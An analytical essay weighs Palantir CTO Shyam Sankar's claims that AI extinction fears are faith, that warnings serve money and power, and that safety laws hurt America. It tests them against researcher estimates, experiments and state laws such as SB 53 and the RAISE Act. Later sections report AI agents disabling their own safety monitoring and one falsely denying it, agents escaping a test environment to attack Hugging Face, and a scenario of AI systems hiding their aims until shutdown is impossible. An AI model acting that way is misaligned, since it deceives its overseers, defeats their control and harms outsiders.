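# Shyam Sankar against AI doom narratives and restrictive AI regulation

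## Who Shyam Sankar is and what he has said about AI doom

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir Technologies, an American company that makes software to help armies, spy agencies and businesses analyze their own data. Since October 2025 he has argued in public against the idea that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or put most people out of work. He believes the warnings come from something like religious belief and bring money and power to the people who issue them, and that laws based on them would hold the United States back. He was blunt about this from the start, and became much blunter in September 2026, when a run of resignations at AI companies made human extinction a subject for Congress.

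### Sankar and Palantir

Sankar joined Palantir in 2006 as one of its earliest hires, according to the profile *Shyam Sankar* on CEOInterviews.AI, a site that collects executives' interviews. He has engineering degrees from Cornell and Stanford. His family fled violence in Nigeria when he was a small child and started again in Orlando, Florida. He told Ross Douthat this history in *What Palantir Sees* (2025), a New York Times interview, when explaining why he became a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve in June 2025. Three other technology executives took commissions with him: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who had earlier spent ten years at Palantir. Sankar accuses the AI industry, which includes OpenAI, of peddling doom. His Army work is on recruiting and workforce planning, which he says keeps it separate from Palantir's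 work. He has also written a book, *Mobilize*, on rebuilding American industry for defense. While promoting it, he told reporters that AI companies serve the national interest by working with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026).

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded Palantir in 2003, and its first work was in national security. Sankar explains its software with the example of a manufacturer that keeps its designs, assembly line, stock and sales orders in four separate systems. Palantir joins the data so that people can run the whole process together. In military use, the software similarly joins satellite images and other intelligence with the weapons available, the lawyers' sign-off and the damage reports afterwards, a sequence that soldiers call the "kill chain". About half the company's work is commercial, across some 50 industries,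 and the other half is for governments.

Palantir gets most of its AI models from other companies and applies them to its customers' data. Its suppliers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are known as frontier labs because they train the most capable models. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses, until the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in a dispute over safeguards on military AI. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports Sankar's claim that the switch had no operational impact. Sankar said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with some whose weights anyone can download, and that the freedom to swap models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. Palantir benefits when customers adopt AI without fear. When Douthat raised this conflict of interest in 2025, Sankar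 called that reading "facile", saying he spends every day building the things that inform his opinion.

### Extinction and unemployment

Sankar uses "doomerism" as a disparaging word for predictions of catastrophe from AI. He applies it to two largely unrelated forecasts, mass unemployment and existential risk. Existential risk is the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its own future. People who worry about this usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whatever comes after it. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

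In the Douthat interview, Sankar moved from the risk of losing control of AI to the risk of losing jobs to it. Douthat had asked about superintelligence, AI so far ahead of people that the country holding it might win any war. Sankar answered that models getting better is no reason to expect a cliff at which they "turn us into house cats". Moments later he called doomerism a "fund-raising shtick", and described a sales pitch that this technology will cause mass unemployment, so people must invest in it or be poor. His evidence was also about jobs. He described a nurse in a Tampa intensive care unit who spends less time collating clinical notes and more at the bedside, and a maker of submarine parts in New Hampshire that spends less time replanning around change orders and more time making parts. Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a ‘Fundraising Shtick’* reported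 the two ideas separately, AGI as a fantasy and job loss as a marketing tactic, which is the better way to read him.

The distinction matters because evidence against one forecast is not evidence against the other. If the Tampa nurse is typical and AI creates work wherever it goes, we still wouldn't know whether a far more capable system would stay under its makers' control. AI could also eliminate the jobs in half the country's offices without killing anyone or escaping human control. Sankar's stories about frontline workers are some evidence against the unemployment forecast, though how much is debatable because he meets these workers through his own job, but they are barely relevant to the extinction forecast.

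He also criticizes the utopians. In a Fox News op-ed, he complains that Americans hear prophecies of job loss, oppression and extinction from one side, and fantasies of a life without toil, sickness or perhaps even death from the other. He writes that both camps "neglect human agency", because people will decide whether AI cuts jobs or creates them, and whether it protects or erodes civil liberties. He still expects AI to make the American worker 50 times more productive, and he told Douthat that he wants the models to get more powerful.

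So he objects to the picture of AI as something that acts on its own. AI safety advocates, the researchers, funders and campaigners who want stronger precautions against severe harm from AI, worry about systems that do things nobody chose. If such systems are possible, then "people will decide" assumes the point in dispute, which is whether people will stay in control.

### What he has said, and when

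His main public statements run over about a year.

- 30 October 2025: The New York Times published the Douthat interview. Besides the "shtick" remark, it has his line that Silicon Valley's secularists are filling a "God-shaped hole" with AGI.
- Early 2026: In Fox Business' *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, which appeared after the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, he blamed Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley for the "doomerism narrative" and said that AI was adding jobs on factory floors.
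- Early 2026, no later than 12 March: Fox News ran his op-ed, which sets out seven principles for putting AI in the hands of American workers and keeping bureaucracy out of their way.
- Mid-2026: At a defense summit in Pennsylvania he told Bloomberg that turning away from AI would be as consequential a mistake as turning away from the atom in the 1970s.
- 14 September 2026: The Free Press, an American opinion and news site, published his long essay against effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. In a post on X he accused effective altruists of attempting a coup.
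- Mid-September 2026: On Fox News he traced the push to slow AI to a "cult-like belief". Bolt (2026), in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*, wrote up his attack on the 16th.
- 11 October 2026: On CBS's *Face the Nation* he described effective altruism as a "millenarian doomsday cult" and said that most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share its outlook. The passage that Gruber (2026) reprinted in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* also has him speaking of "mass psychosis".
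- 29 October 2026: He gave an interview to Stratechery, a newsletter on the business of technology.

Sankar's vocabulary and target both changed over that year. In 2025 he blamed frontier labs that were looking for investors, and the scare story he had in mind was mostly about jobs. By the autumn of 2026 he was blaming a movement, and the story was about extinction.

### The quarrel of September 2026

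In the interim, over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to effective altruism. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic. In his goodbye note, quoted in Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), he warned that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," which is close to a direct denial of what Sankar had told Douthat about ten months earlier.

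Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the warning had 142 million views on X alone. Axios also pointed out that Coxon was a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. That is fair, but Duncan, a critic of the AI safety world, credits him with three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that first makes large models capable. Anthropic's head of alignment science, a more senior employee whose field is getting AI systems to do what people intend, soon agreed that AI could kill humanity. He put the odds of that within ten years at more than 10%, and he kept his job at the company.

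Politicians from both parties voiced concern within a day or so. Among Democrats, Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu revived his proposal for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

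More departures followed at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and Kanchwala (2026) names two in *'Attempted Coup'*. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety there, resigned and wrote that humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophic harm. Josh Engels, who worked in the same field, announced that he had left three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He was concerned that current systems are not aligned well enough to go safely through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By then, chief executives at the labs were also calling for a slowdown, but President Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax".

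The Free Press published Sankar's essay just after running warnings of catastrophe by the historian Niall Ferguson and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, along with a piece by the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that slowing AI down would make it safer. Its editors presented Sankar as a counterweight to the warnings. He began with Coxon and turned quickly to the movement he sees behind him. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse", says its money and ideas run through both the institutions that build AI and those that hope to govern it, and likens its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.

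Three days later, on 17 September, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that labs such as Anthropic want the government to cap what they owe when their models do damage. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, adds that Karp thinks only nationalization could give them such a cap. This is a different accusation from Sankar's. The labs might want a liability cap even if effective altruism had no influence on them, and Sankar's argument doesn't depend on their wanting one.

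### His case as three claims

Sankar's statements amount to three logically independent claims, about belief, motive and rules. For instance, people can profit from a true warning, and a law can do harm even when the danger that prompted it is real.

1. Fear of extinction from AI is a faith. Sankar sees no empirical basis for expecting better models to turn into machines that rule over people, and on *Face the Nation* he described Coxon's warning as theological rather than scientific. He thinks that many of the believers are sincere, which is part of what alarms him.

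2. Warnings of doom serve the people who give them. For the labs the reward is investment. For effective altruists it is power over a technology that, in his telling, they want to keep out of ordinary Americans' hands. Economists have a name for a related worry, regulatory capture: the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates, often by shutting out their rivals.

3. Rules built on these fears would hold America back. Sankar wants AI to strip away bureaucracy, he opposes new layers of "AI governance", and he expects China to gain from any American hesitation. He does accept that somebody has to make AI safe. On *Face the Nation* he assigned that job to the technology industry, as a matter of engineering, and said that companies "cannot abdicate" it.

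## Sankar's claim that fear of extinction is faith, not science

Sankar backs this claim with several arguments of very uneven quality. The weakest are about where the fear comes from, and he spends the most time on those. He spends less on whether AI could do what people fear, although the dispute depends on that.

### The God-shaped hole

Sankar told Douthat that Silicon Valley's secularists were filling a "God-shaped hole" with AGI, and that religious people are the most skeptical of it. On *Face the Nation* a year later, he credited the idea to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and Christian thinker. In the passage that Gruber reprinted, he says many of the people building AI have filled the hole with "the machine God of AGI". In his account, effective altruism is the church of this religion, a doomsday cult with a "messianic complex".

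Sankar has a point about the religious atmosphere. Duncan's essay describes an evening in December 2025 when nearly five hundred people went to a concert hall in Berkeley, California, for a ceremony about the possible extinction of humanity. It had a live band, a choir of 28 and a specially written liturgy, and the chandeliers went out one by one. Employees of organizations that build AI, or try to contain it, filled the seats. Duncan is writing about the rationalists, an internet subculture that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and partly overlaps with effective altruism. Palantir's Peter Thiel funded the rationalists for years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport likewise accuses the labs of "summoning a digital God".

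Sankar's own evidence is weaker. He said that many AI researchers have taken up smoking to show one another how firmly they believe AI will cure cancer. Stan points out that Sankar named no researchers and gave no evidence. Someone who smokes because they expect a cure also expects to live a long time, so the story, if true, would show faith in AI's benefits but not why anyone expects extinction.

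He also gave no source for his statement that most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share the outlook of effective altruism. The figure of 2,000 might be about right for the people who train models at a few frontier labs, but it is surely far too low for everyone in the country who does AI research. The claim that most of them share this outlook is even harder to check. Over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed July's statement asking for a slowdown, but some may not be researchers, and wanting your employer to slow down doesn't make you an effective altruist. The philosopher William MacAskill, a pioneer of the movement, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that effective altruism means looking at the world's big problems and asking "how I can do the most good", which a person could accept without having any opinion about AI.

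Even if Sankar is right about the psychology, the fear could still be correct, because people often reach true beliefs for bad reasons, as when a hypochondriac does have cancer. The argument also applies to people who dismiss the fear, as Douthat noticed. He told Sankar that as a religious man he worries about being too ready to dismiss the stronger AGI scenarios, and suggested that Sankar might be tempted to dismiss them for reasons of his own.

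How people came to a belief does affect how much weight their agreement deserves. If a thousand researchers picked it up from the same few friends and blog posts, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to a thousand. Duncan makes a similar point. He thinks Coxon may well be sincere, but he describes a core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances that includes both the people who evaluate AI systems and the people they evaluate, with no mechanism for handling conflicts of interest. He wants mandatory disclosure and independent replication. So it makes sense to discount head counts from the Bay Area and to look for people who came to the worry some other way.

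Many people outside effective altruism have raised the alarm about AI. Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, names Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was working on neural networks decades before effective altruism existed. He, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari put their names to *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress*, which warns that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". Senator Cruz, who joined the alarm in September, is not an effective altruist either. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. At least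 half of the respondents therefore put the chance at 5% or more, which is too large a share for the concern to be confined to a small sect.

### Coxon's 10%

On *Face the Nation*, Sankar dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning as theology. According to Stan, Coxon estimates a 10% chance that AI ends humanity.

The best-documented estimate of that size comes from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Coxon gave a different figure when he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, six days before Sankar's interview aired. He said it is "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", which "could end in human extinction" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The two figures are compatible, since humanity might lose control and still survive.

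Coxon doesn't seem to have answered Sankar directly, but his testimony shows what a reply would contain. According to Gao (2026), who reported on the hearing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Coxon said that nobody can fully control any of today's AI systems or explain why they do what they do. He expects next year's models to be very strong and thinks AI is close to doing the research that improves AI. He also said that in his old job he was in a sense trying to automate himself, and that AI now writes most of the code there and people check it less carefully than they used to. Any of these claims could be wrong, but an engineer could investigate all of them, which sets them apart from most religious claims.

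Sankar's claim is stronger if he means that nobody has measured the 10%. At the same hearing, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sent representatives, but none of them could say how big the risk is, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Informed people's estimates run from 5% for extinction to more than half for losing control, and the companies gave none, so these estimates are personal judgments and should not be treated as measured failure rates.

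Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that such judgments still count. His example is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the true risk was about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without a large statistical trial to settle the question. Price's rule is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He calculates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. By that standard, Sankar would need good reason to think that the true figure is tiny, and showing that 10% is a guess isn't enough.

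The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone invents a big enough catastrophe and can then demand almost anything, however improbable the story. Price replies that the probabilities given for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, and that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. Sankar could respond that he disputes their expertise. This is why researchers like Russell and Hinton matter so much to the argument. If only Coxon and his friends were worried, the cult charge would seriously weaken Price's reply.

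### No cliff

Sankar's best argument is about the technology. He asks why steadily improving models should ever reach a cliff and leave people as house cats.

Newport gives a more technical version of the argument. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, it will still take many key innovations. He thinks making large language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The labs expect the models to close the gap by programming better versions of themselves, an idea Newport dismisses as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. But he and Sankar reach different conclusions. Newport thinks the labs' obsession with superintelligence makes them reckless, and he wants somebody to intervene.

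Self-improvement is nonetheless the direct answer to Sankar's question. If AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems, progress could speed up sharply, and the past few years would be a poor guide to the next few. Hubinger says in a post that the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence arising from self-improvement, which he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet hostile to Coxon, quotes the post at length.

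A recent estimate offers some evidence against Newport's skepticism. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, people still supervised the work, and leading a quarter of the research is well short of a loop that runs by itself.

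The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the month of the Douthat interview, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores on a fixed test often climb steeply in the middle of the range, so this rise doesn't prove that a cliff is coming, but it does make it hard to say that better models are only incremental improvements. These scores aren't direct evidence about extinction, because an AI that finishes freelance jobs as well as a professional might be perfectly obedient.

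Most of the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, which arrive in one blow, from "accumulative" ones, which build up through smaller harms. Coxon's colleagues who stopped reading the code closely are a mundane example of how people could gradually lose control without deciding to give it up. Turner's scenario ends suddenly, but it doesn't require a jump in ability either. He told the council that a group of superintelligent systems would know that people might try to stop it, so it would probably wait until it was too late for anyone to shut it down; until then, everything would look fine from the outside.

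The Daily Wire fairly complains that Coxon never explains how AI would get from hacking a website to destroying humanity. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, gives the standard answer that a highly capable system whose goals don't quite match ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle to get around, then do something like alter the Earth's environment on a vast scale, killing people through indifference. This is a mechanism, but a sketchy one, and it assumes a planning ability far beyond that of any system Sankar's customers use.

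Sankar also makes a military version of the argument. He told Douthat that fighter jets in the 1970s already had radar that reached beyond the horizon, and that once the pilot pressed the button, a computer guided the missile to its target. By his account, we have had autonomous weapons for fifty years, and today's differ only in degree. This is a reasonable reply to panic about armed drones, but it doesn't address what AI safety advocates mostly fear. A speaker in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* points out that nobody handed humanity its guns. If ten thousand naked people were put on the savanna, their descendants would eventually build nuclear weapons. The speaker thinks the dangerous thing to automate is this ability to invent, which 1970s missiles did not have.

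### Who decides

When Stratechery asked whether effective altruism had turned AI safety into a secular religion, Sankar answered, "Clearly I think so." *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he added that people who talk of utopia or doom reject human agency, and with it the duty to engineer AI carefully. He objects to people's beliefs only when they present them to the public as technical critiques.

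Sankar is right to criticize fatalism, and some people in the field do talk as if the future were already settled. But Coxon's forecast began with "On the current path", and he made it to legislators because he wanted them to change that path, which is an appeal to human agency. The engineering argument has a similar problem. Hubinger says that Anthropic and its staff "do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Sankar may think Hubinger is wrong, but he can hardly accuse him of avoiding the careful engineering Sankar calls for, since that is Hubinger's job.

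It is harder to say whether people will always be the ones deciding. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

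The best-known incident happened last summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Newport blames the people involved, saying that OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment because it wanted a good score on a hacking test. Sankar could fairly cite this as a failure of engineering and human judgment, but the agents also did something that the experiment's designers had not chosen. These cases undermine the assumption that an AI system does only what someone decided it should do, though none of them came close to killing anybody and they don't show that a future system would try.

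Sankar's own field shows how little human judgment can go into a decision. He told *Face the Nation* that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. He insists that AI isn't picking the targets. But four hours for 1,000 strikes leaves about 14 seconds for each. Lawyers and commanders still have to sign off, but a planner with 14 seconds per strike is relying heavily on the machine.

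### The nurse and the submarine parts

Sankar says the labs spend no time with the people who use AI, whereas he has visited the intensive care nurse in Tampa and the maker of submarine parts in New Hampshire. His "ultimate litmus test" is to ask such workers about their children's future in America, given AI. He says they are "wildly positive".

These stories are decent evidence that AI can take over paperwork and leave people more time for the work they trained for. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from Palantir's own customers and nobody has counted the workplaces where things went badly. The stories are also compatible with what worried researchers say. Hubinger, for example, agrees that today's models pose little risk, and fears systems that hospitals don't have yet.

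Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, told the Carnegie Endowment that the leading companies set out to make AI that beats people at every mental task, rather than chatbots. If they succeed, the nurse's experience with a note-summarizing tool will be a poor guide to what that AI can do. Axios adds that the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders can't see. The nurse is therefore poorly placed to judge the warning. Outsiders also have to take much of what the labs say on trust, which is a reason to want the independent checks that Duncan asks for.

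### Does talk of doom distract?

Finally, Sankar complains that the "mass psychosis" about AI is "getting in the way of actually what is happening" with it. Critics on the other side of the AI debate have said something similar for years. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial asking people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. Those critics want more attention for biased algorithms and fake videos, and Sankar wants more for factories and hospitals, but both assume that fear of extinction takes attention away from everything else.

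Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' version in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

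The doom headlines raised people's sense that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people still rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second study, readers of the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts, but the result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest study found no such drop.

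This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between worrying about extinction and worrying about AI's present harms, though five headlines in a survey are much less exposure than the news in the autumn of 2026. The experiments also measured public opinion, and fear of extinction might still distract Congress or research labs. Sankar's own claim, that this fear hides the good AI is already doing, remains untested. Hoes and Gilardi asked about benefits too, but they set out to learn whether the fear hides present harms.

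## Sankar's claim that doom warnings serve money and power

Sankar says frontier labs use doom warnings to raise money and effective altruists use them to gain power. Some of his allies add that the labs want safety rules because the rules would cripple smaller rivals. These charges need separate evidence, since a lab could exaggerate the danger to investors without wanting regulation.

### The fundraising pitch

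Sankar says the labs tell investors that they must buy in or be poor. This message makes sense as a pitch about jobs. If AI does most of the work, income that now goes to wages will go to whoever owns the AI, and a worried person can hedge by buying a share.

The claim that doom warnings are a pitch to investors makes much less sense when the warning is about extinction, because the investors would not survive to profit. Perhaps some investors hear that a product could end the world, conclude that it must be extremely powerful, and expect somebody to prevent the disaster. But Sankar's example isn't evidence that they do. Better evidence would be that labs warn more loudly before funding rounds, or that investors say the danger persuaded them.

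Others share Sankar's suspicion of claims that AI is destroying jobs. Gizmodo cites Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, who thinks companies use AI as a scapegoat for layoffs that have other causes. The writer Cory Doctorow thinks bosses love talk of AI job losses because it frightens their workers. Constantin reports that Sankar told Stratechery that when Palantir's customers adopt AI chiefly to save money on staff, nearly all of them fail to do even that. But Gizmodo also mentions a Stanford study that found AI may already be hurting young graduates looking for work. So employers as well as labs have reasons to make these claims, which may still be partly true.

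Warnings can also cost a lab money. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reports that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit or delay the release of their most powerful models, and that developers blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for talking too much about the risks. One developer was using Anthropic's tools less, partly because of his warnings. That is a single anecdote, and investors' excitement might outweigh some lost customers, but a lab that uses warnings as advertising also loses revenue if they delay its best product.

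Fundraising is an even weaker explanation for warnings from people who have quit the labs. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind, and neither was raising money for his old employer when he gave his warning. Some people who leave do have other incentives. They may want attention, or a job at a nonprofit whose donors share their fears, but those aren't the incentives Sankar described to Douthat.

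### Power and the "coup"

In his Fox News op-ed, Sankar called the job-loss story a ploy to attract investors, get media attention and "consolidate political power". He didn't say there whose power he meant, but he did on X in September 2026, when he accused effective altruists of attempting a coup in which technocrats would set the pace of progress for everyone.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation ten months earlier. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes Sacks's theory that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has turned Americans against AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook,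 and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The largest donor by far was Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work supports scientific and technological progress. The spokesperson said that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. The reply rebuts the idea that the funder is against technology, but it doesn't address how concentrated the money is. It is a problem for one donor to pay so many of a field's salaries, even if the donor is right about everything. However, some of Open Philanthropy's money has gone to technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, so the $1 billion is not a lobbying budget.

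As evidence that the donors' money had swayed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If the donors were trying to shape public opinion, they don't seem to have made their own fears the public's main ones. Participants in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi likewise thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Adelstein also points out that rich people agreeing a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

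"Coup" is the wrong word for what happened in 2026. The employees who signed July's statement asked the White House to slow their companies down, and Coxon took his case to an elected city council. Both governments were free to refuse, and Trump did. For now, the pace of AI is mostly up to a handful of companies whose executives nobody elected, and a law passed by Congress would give voters more say over it. Sankar would have a stronger complaint if he could point to decisions that effective altruists made inside a lab or an agency against the wishes of the people who were supposed to be in charge.

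Sacks's simpler test of sincerity is that labs worried about their own technology should slow down voluntarily. Giving something up is usually better evidence of belief than asking for a law, but a lab that stops alone may just lose customers and influence to competitors who carry on. Both a sincere lab and a cynical one could therefore keep racing while asking for a rule that binds everybody. The test would work better on smaller sacrifices that a lab can bear alone, such as holding back one dangerous model.

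### How a safety rule could shut out rivals

Sankar didn't use the term "regulatory capture" in either the Douthat interview or the op-ed; at most, he implied it when he complained about political power. Others make the charge outright. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks on a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" and mentions Vice President JD Vance's suggestion in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In September 2026 Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Karp, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favor could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from its dominance, so his warning goes against one of his financial interests, although he also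 runs a venture capital firm that backs smaller companies.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser in Washington, sets out the argument most fully in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). In June 2026 Amodei called for giving the federal government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller replies that only rich companies can afford such tests, and that a ten-person start-up can't staff a complicated compliance program. He compares Amodei's proposal to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics.

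To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rule costs every AI company, whatever its size, $3 million a year in testers, lawyers and paperwork. One giant has revenue of $10 billion, and 20 start-ups have $5 million each. Every company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit.

1. The rule costs the giant 0.03% of its revenue. It costs each start-up 60%.
2. Each start-up used to make $1 million a year. Now it loses $2 million, so it closes or sells itself.
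3. The start-ups' customers were spending $100 million a year between them. If half of that spending moves to the giant, the giant earns another $10 million in profit.
4. After paying its own $3 million, the giant is $7 million a year better off.

So a company can benefit financially from a costly rule if its profit from the customers it picks up exceeds the cost of complying. The giant could be honest about the danger, sincerely want the rule, and still make the $7 million.

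If the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, it slightly favors newcomers. The start-ups pay nothing and keep their customers, while the giant pays $3 million without gaining anything.

Both main American state laws on frontier AI have an exemption like this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Those developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold mainly have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety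 incidents.

New York's legislature originally wrote the RAISE Act to cover developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

Neither law applies to Miller's ten-person start-up unless it can pay for one of the largest training runs in the world. Even a lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors is exempt from the heavier duties until it has sales. The simple regulatory capture argument therefore fails for these two laws. Whether it holds for Amodei's federal proposal, which Miller was criticizing, depends on details such as who pays for the tests and how large a model must be to need one. Legislators could also lower a threshold later, and big customers might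 demand the same paperwork from small suppliers that the law doesn't cover.

The industry's behavior also fits poorly with the claim of regulatory capture. Before SB 53, California considered SB 1047, which would have required documentation and review from the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the tech industry fought it "with all their might", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Companies don't usually fight that hard against rules that would protect them from competitors. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, but that law binds Anthropic and exempts most of the start-ups that might one day replace it.

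### How AI companies influence policy

The best study of the question is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, from early 2024, before either state law existed. They define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. This is broader than what most people in the AI debate mean by the term, since it includes lobbying by companies to weaken rules. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers from the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also searched public records and news reports for evidence of industry influence.

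Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were skeptical. One said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said AI companies weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't commercialized their products. That reason is out of date now that the labs have large sales. Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

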